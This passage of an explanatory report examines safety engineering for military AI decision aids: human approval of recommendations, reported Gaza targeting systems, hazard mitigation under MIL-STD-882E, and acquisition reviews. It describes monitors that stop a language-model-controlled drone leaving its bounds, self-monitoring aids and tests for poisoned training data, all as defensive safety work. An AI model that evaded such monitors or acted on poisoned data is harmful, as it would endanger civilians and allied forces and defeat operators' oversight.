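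First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen reportedly began DASH 3 as a sceptic, found that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and came to trust the system more. Her increased trust is reasonable if she kept correcting the remaining 20%. But a crew that had stopped checking the outputs could also report growing trust, so such reports are weak evidence of safety.

MASH added another difficulty by linking three tools, which identified objects, matched weapons to them and generated courses of action. If each tool were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 91% of the time. An operator who saw just the final plan might not know which step had gone wrong. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. At five or six taskings in the same period,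 the team has 8 to 12 minutes for each. That may be plenty, but the error rate would have to be measured to know.

Henley's later account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no speed or error figures for the next DASH. It quotes the laboratory's lead for the experiment as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's "cognitive resources". Safety depends partly on whether the operator uses that spare attention to check the advice or to handle more of it.

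In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes a person "in the loop", who helps to construct the decision, from one "on the loop", who is left to "just make some final decisions" after the computer has made, sorted and prioritised all the recommendations. Both arrangements satisfy a rule that a human must give final approval. But someone who sees only the finished plan has to reconstruct the assumptions that a person who helped to build it would already know.

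### Reported use in Gaza

The best-known claims about human approval in war concern Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed the public evidence up to September 2024. They had no privileged access to the systems, so they present their information as indicative of trends.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has acknowledged using AI tools to help identify targets. It reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war in Gaza, about 430 a day. Most of the reporting on these tools covers two systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel reportedly recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender reportedly scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

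How carefully people checked the output is in dispute. Anonymous military sources told the magazine *+972* that intelligence staff checked samples of Lavender's list for two weeks, then stopped after finding it 90% accurate. The sources said staff initially spent about 20 seconds on each one, making sure the target was male. Another source described pressure on staff working with Gospel, whose superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

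The IDF reject this account. In June 2024 they described both systems as tools that help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and insisted that human analysts always identify the targets. They have also said that operational and legal teams examine Gospel's recommendations. The public evidence does not show which account better describes daily practice.

The number of attacks also doesn't show how carefully people reviewed each target. At an hour per target, reviewing 430 targets a day would take about 54 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A large military could provide that many, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

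If the allegation about the 20-second check is true, the check was a very weak safeguard. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people as fighters and is wrong about 100 of them, in line with its reported 90% accuracy. If 20 of those 100 are women, checking that each person is male catches those 20 errors and misses the 80 men. Spending a minute on the same check would catch no more. To catch the remaining errors, the reviewer needs evidence about whether each person is a fighter.

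### The cost of rejecting good advice

In the missile-defence scenario, operators who distrusted the aid lost time they could not spare. If the DASH 3 figures held outside the experiment, they would give a rough estimate of how much operators could lose by distrusting such an aid.

Suppose the best tool produces 1,000 plans, of which 970 are viable. A reviewer catches all 30 bad plans but also rejects 97 good ones, or 10%, and replaces every rejected plan with a human one. If 48% of human plans are viable, the replacements add about 61 viable plans to the 873 that the reviewer kept. That makes about 934 viable plans, compared with 970 without review. Even a reviewer who catches every bad plan improves the result only if they reject less than about 3% of the good ones.

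This calculation is unfair to people because they were working on unfamiliar problems, and because a reviewer could choose another of the machine's plans instead of writing a new one. It also counts every unworkable plan as equally bad. A plan that sends an aircraft without enough fuel is a serious mistake, but one that bombs a hospital is worse, and a commander might accept losing several good plans to stop it. The calculation still shows that human review can reduce the quality of plans when the aid is better than the reviewer.

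Operators often have good reason to distrust an aid. In the earlier example of an aid watching 1,000 tracks, about two-thirds of the "hostile" labels were false alarms. Operators would soon learn this and might begin to reject two labels in three. Their overall level of trust would then match the aid's record.

But if operators could not tell true alarms from false ones, they would approve attacks on about 6.6 harmless aircraft and reject warnings about 6.3 of the 9.5 attackers that the aid had found. If they approved every warning, they would miss none of those attackers but would attack all 19.8 harmless aircraft. Neither policy is acceptable. Operators need evidence about the particular aircraft, and telling them how much to trust the aid does not provide it.

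Wrong approvals are also more likely to be noticed than wrong rejections. If an operator approves a false label and an airliner crashes, investigators will examine the decision, but a mistaken rejection of a good warning may go unnoticed if the attacker turns away for some other reason. A navy that learned only from accidents would therefore miss many wrong rejections.

### Interdependence analysis

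A hazard log entry of "operator approves" doesn't specify what the operator needs in order to approve well. Bruce Nagy and Scot Miller adapted a design method to identify those needs in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (2021). They divide a job into tasks, then into the capacities that each task requires. For each capacity, they list who or what performs it, who can support the performer, and how the two interact.

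In the original method, analysts use colours to rate each performer's ability to do a task. Green means that the performer can do it, yellow that it is less than perfectly reliable, orange that it has some capacity but not enough, and red that it has none. The ratings are subjective, but they can show whether there is more than one way to complete a task. If only the aid can identify an aircraft, it is a single point of failure, however many people approve the result.

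The person and the machine must then be observable, predictable and directable to each other. Each has to be able to see what the other is doing, anticipate what it will do next and influence it. For the warship, an analysis might produce requirements like these:

| | What the operator needs from the aid | What the aid needs from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The age of the radar data and a warning that the aircraft is unlike the training data | A record that the crew has called the aircraft and got no answer |
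| Predict | When the recommendation will expire | How long the operator needs to review it |
| Direct | A way to correct a wrong input, ask for a new assessment or refuse | A way to ask the operator for a missing identification |

It is easy to forget that the software needs a figure for how long a review takes. Without one, it may issue a recommendation with only five seconds left to decide, leaving the operator to approve it by reflex.

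Nagy and Miller tried the method on the earlier study's two delivery robots. Their table lists 15 numbered capacities, and the user interacts with most of them through one graphical interface. The interface lets the user take manual control, change or cancel a delivery, check the recipient's appearance and switch from a machine-learning function to a traditional one. It also shows the statistics behind the mission planner's estimates, including how an algorithm has filled gaps in the data.

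In *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, as in Nagy's earlier study, part of Miller and Nagy's purpose was to avoid code analysis by making a function less autonomous. They define an autonomous function as one without human monitoring or intervention, so adding either would lower its criticality.

This reasoning is risky if a programme applies it mechanically. For the algorithm that selects the mission planner's inputs, the table lists an evaluator as the supporting human, not the user running the mission. An evaluator who checks the statistics before deployment can find a design fault but cannot stop a bad recommendation during a fight. The programme should count that work as testing, not also as a human check in operation.

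The image-recognition function has a different weakness, because the user confirms the recipient's identity "as seen by the robot" and so relies on the same camera as the network. The user may recognise a face that the network gets wrong, but a blurred or manipulated picture could mislead both. The interface is also a common point of failure. If it freezes or shows the wrong robot's picture, the user could lose several of the controls that justified the lower grade.

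Nagy and Miller recognise part of this problem. They call final approval authority "meaningless" if the user lacks confidence in how the algorithm is handling difficult data. But confidence alone does not make approval meaningful, because an operator can trust the algorithm too much. Nagy and Miller also accept that in some systems a human check on identity may not be feasible, and that someone may have to accept the risk.

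The paper analyzes one invented system with an interface designed for this kind of analysis, and it warns that other systems may not be so well designed. It did not test whether users caught more errors as a result. The method helps identify what a meaningful check would require. Those requirements should then be tested, and the criticality grade should not change until the tests succeed.

### When approval is a real safeguard

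The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns against a human "rubber stamp". In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC explains how one aid can merge several analyses that people used to do separately. The user can then only choose whether to rely on the system, and may be willing to question the output but unable to. The ICRC's proposed remedies amount to giving the user time to deliberate, another source of information and a practical ability to disregard the output.

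The operator needs enough time for the whole check, including the wait for an answer and the action that follows. The warship's operator has 40 seconds. If another ship needs 25 seconds to identify the aircraft and the operator needs ten to compare the answers and decide, the check fits with five seconds to spare. If the other ship needs a minute, the operator cannot complete the check in time, even though it is in the procedures.

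The ICRC notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. This is good advice for a planned strike on a building, which staff can often postpone. It is much less useful to a ship that may be under attack, where waiting can kill the crew. An approval step that is a strong safeguard for the planned strike can therefore offer little or no protection on the ship.

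**Independent information** must be able to contradict the aid when the aid is wrong. A second radar may do this if the first has a fault, but not if an enemy decoy looks the same to both. Flight plans can reveal an ally whose transponder is broken, if the plans are up to date. The aid's explanation can help expose an obvious mistake, such as an impossible altitude, but it cannot count as a second source because it comes from the same data and model as the recommendation.

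**Authority to refuse** depends on both the rules and what happens to people who refuse. An officer may have the formal right to reject advice but expect punishment for any attack that gets through. Targets for the number of approvals would also discourage refusal. The design also has to define what happens if the operator does nothing. If the ship fires automatically when the 40 seconds run out, inaction counts as approval, and an operator who is still checking can no longer refuse.

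All three conditions have to hold at the same time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could decline to fire, but had about a minute to decide and poor access to outside information. An operator with ten minutes and a second source but no authority to refuse would be just as ineffective.

A programme should measure how many of the aid's errors its operators catch. This is easier than measuring the aid's rare failures, because testers can plant wrong recommendations in an exercise. By the 3/n rule, crews who catch all 30 of 30 independent planted errors probably miss no more than about 10% of errors of that kind. The testers should plant subtle errors as well as obvious ones, and also count how much good advice the crews reject. Crews who know that an exercise contains planted errors will probably look harder than a tired crew late in a patrol, so the measured catch rate is likely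 to be higher than the rate on patrol.

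## What can be done about a hazard once it is found?

A crew that catches most of an aid's planted errors gives some protection, but MIL-STD-882E ranks procedures and training last among the ways to reduce a risk. The Department of Defense lists five kinds of mitigation in order of decreasing effectiveness. A programme should move down the list only when the better options are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. For the damaged ally that the warship's aid labels hostile, the options might be:

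| Preference | Mitigation | Warship example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design that eliminates the hazard | Remove engagement recommendations, so that the aid only displays tracks |
| 2 | Change the design to reduce severity or probability | Retrain the classifier with recordings of damaged friendly aircraft |
| 3 | Add engineered features or devices | Fit an interlock that blocks fire into the corridor for returning allies |
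| 4 | Add warning devices | Warn on screen that the aircraft is unlike the training data |
| 5 | Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Train crews to try a second radio frequency before approving |

The first option removes the false recommendation, but the crew could still misidentify the ally on its own. It also removes advice that might have saved the ship from a real attacker. The standard allows for such conflicts, since it calls for the lowest acceptable risk within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance.

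Operator approval appears to belong in the last row, because it is a procedure. The standard says programmes should avoid relying on that row alone for a hazard that could be Catastrophic or Critical. Making the operator's approval a warship's only safeguard against such a hazard goes against this advice.

When the hazard is a missed attack, the aid is itself a mitigation, but it ranks only fourth because it works by warning people. A longer-range radar that gave the crew 90 seconds instead of 40 would rank higher than a better aid because it is a design change.

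The order is a starting point and does not measure how well each fix works. Suppose retraining cuts the share of allied aircraft that are falsely labeled from one in 100 to one in 200, while an interlock blocks all but one in 1,000 wrongful shots. Retraining ranks higher, but the interlock prevents far more deaths inside the corridor.

### Johnson's four strategies

Johnson groups mitigations for AI systems into four strategies:

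| Strategy | Methods | Warship example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Interpretable models, and removal of variables that do not cause the outcome | Developers remove time of day as an input, because most recordings of friendly aircraft come from daytime exercises |
| Safety reserves | Validated training data, and enough time and resources for training and validation | Developers collect twice as many recordings of damaged aircraft as their tests suggest they need |
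| Safe failure | Human override, self-monitoring and explanations | The aid withdraws its label when its inputs conflict, and the operator takes over |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings and continuing evaluation | A team ashore checks a sample of labels from each patrol |

"Inherently safe" is too strong a name for the first strategy, which reduces the hazard but does not eliminate it. A classifier that ignores the time of day can still mislabel an ally. Removing that variable might also lower the classifier's test score, if the test recordings come from the same daytime exercises. A programme that chose the model with the best score would then put the misleading variable back.

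Safety reserves are like the margins engineers build into bridges, but a margin is harder to define for data. An engineer can design a beam for twice the expected load, whereas doubling the number of recordings may add little margin if they all show the same kind of damage.

Johnson does not rank the strategies. "Safe failure" includes both software that withdraws its own label, which is an engineered feature, and a manual override, which works only if a trained person uses it in time. MIL-STD-882E ranks these mitigations far apart. Johnson and colleagues say designers must tailor each strategy to the application, so the list alone does not show which one a warship needs.

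### The mitigations in Cruz and colleagues

Cruz and colleagues assign mitigations to five phases of a defence programme. The table shows how many entries they made for the three battle scenarios. A failure mode can appear in several phases.

| Phase | Main mitigations | Entries | Mainly training, updates or written standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept refinement | Response-time standards, concept of operations, training standards | 10 | 8 |
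| Technology development | Time limits in software, suitable algorithms, use of operator input | 18 | 0 |
| System development and demonstration | Programming for response times and priorities | 11 | 0 |
| Production | Programming, compatibility with other aids | 17 | 0 |
| Operations and support | Software updates, revised concept of operations, refresher training | 26 | 24 |
| All | | 82 | 32 |

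Training, updates and written standards make up almost 40% of the entries and nearly all the work after fielding. Not all of them fall in the lowest tier of MIL-STD-882E, which includes training and procedures but does not mention software updates. An update that retrains a classifier changes the design. Of the 24 entries in the last phase, 17 are updates to software or data. Without those 17, at most 15 of the 82 entries are in the lowest tier.

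Many of the higher-ranking entries specify very little, which is a different weakness. The team's most common mitigation, "programming", applies to 18 risks. For an aid that relies on meaningless patterns, the team recommends programming it to use proper algorithms. This restates the goal, and a developer would still need to know which patterns are meaningless and how to test for them.

A user's failure to make a time-critical decision in missile defence is rated High, but the team's tables list only training, an up-to-date concept of operations and a required reaction time as mitigations. MIL-STD-882E discourages relying on such measures alone for a hazard that could kill. A required reaction time does not help users think faster, and it could encourage them to approve advice without checking it.

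Two other proposals reduce disagreement between the aid and its users but make their judgments less independent. The team want both to follow the same concept of operations, but if that document is out of date, both will make the same mistake. They also want the aid to take the user's recommendation into account. An operator who suspects that an aircraft is hostile could enter that opinion, see the aid's score rise and mistake the increase for independent confirmation.

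Cruz and colleagues also argue that successful live-fire events build confidence in AI. They cite Project Convergence, a 2020 US Army exercise with a 98% success rate against aerial threats. Success in a planned exercise is weak evidence about unfamiliar threats, so the added confidence could be misplaced. Their proposal to use the aids extensively in wargames is better, because it could expose conflicts between strategic and tactical aids while the design is still easy to change.

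### Recognising unfamiliar aircraft

Software can compare each new track with the training data, for example by measuring how far its speed, height and radar signature are from those of the nearest recorded examples. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the aid warns that the track's label may be unreliable.

The comparison can be almost instantaneous, but the operator then has to interpret the warning, which could be caused by a damaged allied aircraft or the enemy's newest missile. If crews learned to treat the warning as a sign of a harmless aircraft, they would be least protected against new weapons. The method can also miss a damaged allied aircraft if the damage makes it fly like the attackers in the training data.

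SERC (2025), a US university research centre that works for the Department of Defense, summarised about 60 talks from a September 2025 workshop. One team working on drones had built software to identify sensor anomalies in systems that help aircraft detect and avoid each other. The software outperformed the methods the team compared it with, but the team had not yet measured how much the anomalies degraded the avoidance system. The result suggests that software can detect unusual data, which is only the first step towards a better decision.

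Too many warnings would lead to alarm fatigue, which Kroll and Berzins list as a weakness of human supervision. Designers can raise the threshold to reduce false warnings, but the aid will then miss more unfamiliar aircraft.

### Correcting the confidence score

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the aid is right. Suppose developers test the aid on recordings kept out of its training, and it scores 200 tracks at about 95% hostile. If only 160 of those tracks were hostile, the screen should show 80% instead of 95%. Developers can correct the whole range of scores this way, and the correction adds almost no delay.

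The correction depends on the mix of traffic in the recordings. In the air-route example, a score of 95% should have been about 16% because only one unidentified aircraft in 100 was hostile. Staff could enter a local estimate of that proportion and let the aid adjust the score, but the result depends heavily on the estimate. If they entered one in 20 instead, the adjusted score would be 50%. The aid should therefore display the estimate next to the score, so that the operator can see when it no longer matches the traffic.

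### Withholding advice

An aid can also be designed to withhold its recommendation when its confidence is low. This prevents some bad advice, but it can be a hazard during an attack. Cruz and colleagues rate the failure of a ship's aid to respond in time as a High risk, and deliberately withholding advice would have the same effect.

The benefit of withholding an aid's label depends on how well operators would do without it. Suppose the aid correctly identifies 70% of the aircraft in a difficult group. If operators with 40 seconds can identify 80% of them unaided, the aid should withhold its label. But if a faster threat leaves only 15 seconds and the operators' unaided accuracy falls to 50%, withholding the label would lead to more errors. A fixed confidence threshold for withholding labels would be wrong in one of these cases. To set a better one, developers would have to measure operators'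 unaided accuracy at several time limits and decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

A compromise is to withhold only the label. The screen could still show the aircraft's course, its speed and the last moment to fire, with a clear message that the aid cannot identify the aircraft. Without that message, an operator might take a missing label to mean there is no threat.

### Expiry times on recommendations

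Cruz and colleagues propose limiting how long the aid waits for a response. When the limit passes, the aid would update its recommendation with the latest data and notify the user. For the ship, the limit would also depend on how close the threat is. They did not test the idea, but it directly addresses stale advice.

The main difficulty with letting recommendations expire is the time needed to replace them. Suppose each recommendation on a warship expires after 15 seconds and the aid takes ten seconds to produce another. Over 40 seconds, the operator would have current advice for the first 15 seconds, none for the next ten, and current advice again for the last 15. The aid could avoid the gap by calculating continuously, but the recommendation might then change while the operator was reading it.

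It can be better for the aid to withdraw a recommendation when the situation changes than after a set time. It could do so if the target turns away or another aircraft comes within five kilometres of the target. This would cover the case of the allied fighter that closes in on the enemy during the aid's ten-second delay, provided the ship's radar has detected the fighter. The operator would still lose time reassessing the shot, so a real attacker could benefit from flying close to other aircraft.

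### Independent sensor checks

A second sensor reduces one kind of error at the expense of another. Suppose the warship analyses radar and infrared data separately. Each method detects 95% of attackers and wrongly labels 2% of harmless aircraft hostile, and their errors are independent. Among 1,000 aircraft, ten of them hostile, the average results would be:

| Rule for recommending an engagement | Harmless aircraft labelled hostile | Attackers missed |
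|---|---|---|
| Use radar only | 19.8 | 0.5 |
| Both sensors must indicate "hostile" | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Either sensor is enough | 39.2 | 0.03 |

If both sensors must agree, false alarms almost disappear but the ship misses about twice as many attackers. That may be the right choice near a civil air route but not during a mass missile attack. The second sensor also takes time, so if the infrared camera needs 15 seconds, the operator has 25 seconds instead of 40.

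Checks on simple physical limits are easier to build. In a talk that SERC summarises, Matthew Harris of the company SAIF Autonomy described a safety monitor for drones controlled by a language model. The monitor, which is separate from the model, intervenes if the drone is about to leave its permitted area or exceed its payload limit. In live flights, it predicted and prevented violations. The summary gives no failure rate, but a flight trial is stronger evidence than most proposals for decision aids have.

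The warship's interlock works in a similar way, because software can easily check whether a shot would enter a corridor, while checking whether an aircraft is friendly is harder. Kroll and Berzins note that it is difficult to validate the assumptions behind proofs that any behaviour within set bounds will be safe. The interlock protects allies only if they stay in the corridor, which a damaged aircraft may be unable to do.

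### An aid that monitors its own reasoning

Johnson's most ambitious proposal is "metacognition", in which an AI system monitors its own knowledge and outputs. If it detects high uncertainty or a possible failure, it alerts the operator and reverts to manual operation. She lists 14 capabilities, including recognising unfamiliar situations, predicting the system's own failures, identifying high-risk courses of action and keeping a memory of past errors.

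*Harnessing Metacognition for Safe and Responsible AI* (Haase, Mehalick and colleagues, 2025) also describes metacognition as a promising approach to safety. Johnson's slides present a concept but report no tests of it, so it is best treated as a research plan.

A monitor would also make errors. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A monitor that catches 80% of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones would raise 65 alerts, 49 of them false, and miss four errors. It would do worse if it used the same faulty data as the aid, since both could treat a false radar track as normal.

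Johnson also wants the system to repair itself. A repair during a patrol could restore a failed component, but if it changes how the model labels aircraft, the crew will be using an untested version. Switching to a tested backup would be safer.

Reverting to manual operation is the most doubtful part of the proposal in a fast engagement. If the crew needs 60 seconds to identify an aircraft unaided, handing over the task with 40 seconds left is too late. Kroll and Berzins add that people lose skills they do not practise and can become confused about which mode a system is in. Very short warning can also call for more automation, so when a system is uncertain and time is short, there would be reasons both to revert to manual operation and to automate more.

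Sharing control does not automatically avoid this problem. At the SERC workshop, Aditya Singh of George Washington University described simulations of an uncrewed vehicle crossing a minefield. Combining human and machine control often produced unpredictable trade-offs, and the results did not simply fall between those of a person alone and a machine alone. A navy would therefore have to test each handover as a separate design.

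### Searching for failures on purpose

Ordinary tests can miss a dangerous error because the conditions that cause it are rare. Suppose the warship's classifier fails only within a band that covers 1% of possible heights and 1% of possible speeds. If testers choose both values at random, only one test in 10,000 will reach the failure on average.

At the SERC workshop, Jon Vigil of OptTek Systems described methods that search for unsafe cases. The software runs a test, measures how close the result came to being unsafe, and uses that to choose the next test. It needs no access to the model's internal workings. Vigil's team used the approach on a driving simulator, collision-avoidance systems and adaptive control models, and found unsafe regions that conventional tests had missed. They were still working on extending it to models that use images or many inputs.

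For the warship, the search might start with a friendly aircraft that the classifier barely labels correctly, then vary its height, speed and turn rate until the label changes. This works best when the score falls gradually as these values approach the failure. If the label is wrong only at one isolated combination of values, the scores around it won't guide the search there.

Testers cannot treat the results of an automated search for failures as a failure rate. If a classifier fails in 40 of a search's 500 runs, it does not necessarily fail 8% of the time, because the software selects conditions that are likely to cause failures. The search identifies situations to fix, but testers need a separate set of representative trials to measure how common those situations are.

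Corrupted training data needs its own tests. Akond Rahman of Auburn University reported that 76% of 278 open-source machine-learning projects had no test cases, and none of the 278 explicitly tested for the wrong labels that an attacker could cause by altering the training data. His team's method, which changes labels to simulate such an attack, was faster and more effective than a traditional alternative. These were public projects, so the figures may not apply to military software, but a navy that reuses open-source code should not assume that someone else has done this testing.

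### Monitoring after fielding

Testing before deployment tends to overestimate how well a system will perform. Kroll and Berzins argue that real-world performance is necessarily lower than test estimates, because any data set represents only part of the world. They leave open how much lower it will be and whether an enemy can reduce it further.

Erin Lanus of Virginia Tech told the same workshop that the testing schedule should depend on how often a model changes. Her team studied AI for electronic warfare and proposed one-time, periodic or continuous tests. A frozen classifier might need tests at regular intervals and after each update, while a model that learns during a patrol would need them continuously.

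Monitoring reveals a problem sooner when the relevant cases occur more often. Suppose a ship tracks 100 harmless aircraft a day and the rate of false "hostile" labels doubles from 2% to 4%. After one day, there would be four false labels on average instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After ten days, there would be 40 instead of 20, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the ship meets only one damaged ally a year, the same method could take decades to detect a change in how the aid labels them.

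The calculation also assumes that someone later learns what each aircraft was. Without that information, software can still monitor the inputs and warn that speeds or routes have shifted, but it cannot detect whether the labels have become less accurate.

If monitoring reveals a new hazard or a higher risk, MIL-STD-882E requires the appropriate authority to formally accept that risk. After a serious mishap, the programme office must also recommend changes to the equipment, especially ones that minimise human error. If the warship shot down an ally, retraining the crew would not be enough to meet the standard.

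## How has the method been used in defence acquisition?

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, makes each programme's lead systems engineer responsible for applying MIL-STD-882E. Before people or equipment are exposed to a known hazard, the engineer must document that the appropriate official has accepted the remaining risk. The size of the risk determines which official must accept it.

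| Remaining risk | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative formally agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The acquisition executive, a service's top buying official | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager | No |

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) still listed the 2020 instruction among the governing documents as of November 2025.

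For the warship, the risk of shooting down an ally was Serious if a broken transponder and a wrong label were assumed to be independent, but High if they were assumed to be linked. That assumption could determine who has to sign for the risk. A programme manager can accept a potentially fatal risk alone only if analysts rate the mishap Improbable, so a manager who is behind schedule has a reason to welcome an optimistic estimate.

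According to a 2012 briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a risk acceptance is valid only for a given system configuration, set of operating parameters and environment. If an official accepted the aid's risk for patrols in the open ocean, a patrol beside a civil air route would need a new decision. On a strict reading, a retrained classifier would also need one.

### Safety reviews before fielding

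A large US weapons programme passes three main decision points. Milestone A begins work on maturing the technology, Milestone B begins full development and Milestone C begins production. Engineers also hold a preliminary design review of the overall design and a critical design review of the details.

The Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014), a manual amended in 2018, suggests scheduling safety reviews around these events. It covers weapons that two or more parts of the department will use, and it requires a review before units field them. For the warship's aid, a sensible schedule might be:

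| Point in the programme | Hazard analysis | A question for the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| After Milestone A | Functional hazard analysis | What harm follows from a wrong, late or missing label? |
| Preliminary design review | Control diagram, unsafe control actions and software grades | Which safeguards work without the aid's label? |
| Critical design review | Subsystem hazard analysis and FMEA | Do the training data include damaged friendly aircraft? |
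| Before trials with a crew | Remaining risks and who accepted them | Could the trial itself hurt anyone? |
| Before fielding | Test results and reassessed risks | How many planted errors did crews catch? |
| After a change that affects safety | Every analysis that the change touches | Did retraining alter the labels of other aircraft? |

The question about training data may come too late in this schedule, because the programme may already have bought the wrong recordings by the critical design review. Green summarises proposals from August 2023 that would bring the work forward. Safety engineers would examine the data set during the preliminary hazard analysis and use the functional hazard analysis to justify which data the programme buys. They would also carry out an FMEA of the data, which for the warship might include rows for a missing type of aircraft, a mislabelled recording and a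 radar setting that no ship uses any more.

The Department of Defense already expects every programme to do a version of FMEA as part of its reliability work. Reliability engineers look for things that break, though, so their tables might never include a wrong label.

The Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board is the Navy's independent agent for reviewing weapon safety programmes, according to a 2008 NDIA briefing. The board set up a software panel, whose technical experts examine programs more thoroughly than the full board can. An organisation chart in a 2005 NDIA briefing shows members from the fleet, the Naval Safety Center and the bomb-disposal community, among others, and makes the programme manager responsible for accepting risk. These descriptions are old, but Green still listed the board's reviews among a safety team's duties in 2023.

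The Army has its own board, and the Air Force has one for non-nuclear munitions and another for directed-energy weapons such as lasers. For a joint weapon, the boards work together and issue a single set of findings.

Reviews under the joint manual may not cover every decision aid. The manual applies to weapons, weapon systems, ammunition and items that contain explosives. Reviewers could hardly assess a ship's air-defence system without the aid that tells the crew when to fire. But a program that ranks targets on a laptop at headquarters contains no explosives, and the aircraft that later drops the bomb may have passed its own review years before. The program might therefore not be reviewed, even though a bad ranking could kill as many people as a false label on the ship.

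A decision aid can also miss independent review because it costs too little. The Department of Defense requires an independent technical risk assessment of its major programmes before each milestone and production decision. The assessment team should come from outside the programme office and its chain of command. Programmes below the major category do not need this assessment, and a decision aid can be cheap compared with the ship that carries it.

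### Software updates and the 45-day rule

The Department of Defense introduced the Software Acquisition Pathway in 2020, after long-standing criticism that its buying rules were too rigid and slow for modern software. Department memoranda have since directed software-heavy programmes to use it. Lugo and Davis describe two phases. In the planning phase, the programme writes its strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. In the execution phase, developers build a basic working version and then release improvements in short cycles, while users comment throughout.

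Frequent releases fit badly with a process built around a few large design reviews. Under the joint manual, a programme must submit its safety data at least 45 days before the boards meet. If developers release a new version of the aid every two weeks, they will have released three more by the time the boards discuss the one submitted.

The Department of Defense lets the boards meet by video or work by correspondence. After a change, they need to review only the changed components and any others whose safety the change affects. This saves reviewers work on ordinary software. If a programmer corrects the display's clock, for example, they can look at just the clock and the components that use it. It saves much less work when developers retrain a classifier, because any label could change and the reviewers would have to consider everything the aid does.

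Smaller programmes also have more freedom over their safety paperwork. The Department of Defense requires programmes on the major weapons pathway to keep a document recording the results of their safety and environmental analyses. Programmes on other pathways may tailor this document to their schedule and performance requirements. Tailoring is reasonable for payroll software, but for the warship's decision aid it could remove the record that a later team needs to understand why someone accepted a risk.

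The board could reconcile frequent releases with review by approving limits in advance. Developers could release a retrained classifier without a new meeting if it passed a fixed set of tests, including one on damaged friendly aircraft, and kept the same inputs and role. A version that failed a test, or that began sending recommendations straight to the launcher, would go back to the board. The tests would need replacing regularly, because developers who repeatedly retrain against the same set will eventually fit the model to it.

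### A targeting aid on the software pathway

Lugo and Davis examined whether the pathway's rules specify what a programme office should do about AI. They used a hypothetical targeting aid that combines optical images, radar and signals intelligence and recommends targets to a human operator. It runs on equipment near the front, where communications may fail. They compared it with a hypothetical flight-planning program that calculates fuel-efficient routes without machine learning.

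They took both through the planning phase and checked 20 governing documents for guidance on five concerns. "Explicit" guidance gives a programme a direct requirement, role or trigger. "Partial" guidance is relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" means that there is none. The targeting aid received these ratings:

| Concern | Rating | What a programme office would still have to work out |
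|---|---|---|
| Data and the rights to use them | Partial | What to record about the origin, labelling quality and versions of the training data |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if the office finds the supplementary guidance on AI |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | How to link each release to the data, model and settings behind it |
| Support after fielding | Partial | When falling performance calls for retraining or a new authorisation |
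| Human oversight | Partial | How to show at a review that people can supervise and override the aid |

The existing guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner. The planner's data come from known suppliers, and a reviewer can check a route against fuel, weight and weather. The comparison with the flight planner is the study's best feature because it suggests that the gaps in the guidance come from AI and not just from vague rules about software.

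Two of the gaps directly affect hazard analysis. If the aid recommends a wrong target and the programme has not kept records linking each release to its data, investigators with a correct fault tree may still be unable to tell whether the cause was a software attack, poisoned training data or a compromised model. Lugo and Davis also warn of "procedural flattening", in which an office treats a major change to the model as a routine software update, so the changed model skips the checks it needs.

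The ratings deserve some caution because one person assigned all of them, and a second expert might not agree. That person had experience of defence acquisition, and Lugo and Davis acknowledge the limitation of relying on a single rater. The standard also seems uneven. Testing is rated "explicit" because supplementary documents give good guidance on it, while human oversight is rated only "partial" although supplementary documents cover it too. The difference may be fair, since the testing guidance is more detailed and every programme must write a test strategy, but a stricter reader could rate both as "partial". Although the introduction describes some of the guidance as "weaker or absent", none of the five overall ratings is "absent".

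Hazard analysis was not one of the study's five concerns. The 20 documents include the engineering instruction that requires MIL-STD-882E, but not the standard itself. The study therefore provides indirect evidence about safety work. It shows that an office may lack the data records and update rules needed for a hazard analysis of a trained model, but it does not show how often real programmes skip the analysis.

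Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI. It would require an annex on training data, written triggers for retraining and for returning to an earlier version, and a record connecting data versions to model parameters. A programme could adopt these without waiting for the new branch, but its office would have to know it needed them.

### Advice from CNA and the Air Force

*AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), CNA's action plan for the US Navy, is advice, and it came before most of the research on decision aids. Lewis argues that the Pentagon had taken concrete institutional steps on AI ethics but not on AI safety, which needs different experts. An ethicist can help decide whether a navy should use an aid near civilian traffic, but it takes engineers and operators to find out whether the aid confuses airliners with bombers.

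On decision aids, Lewis focuses mainly on how people and software work together, and warns against trusting the aids too little or too much. An aid that learns by watching operators may learn their bad habits. If the warship's crews routinely skipped the second radio call, the aid might stop suggesting it.

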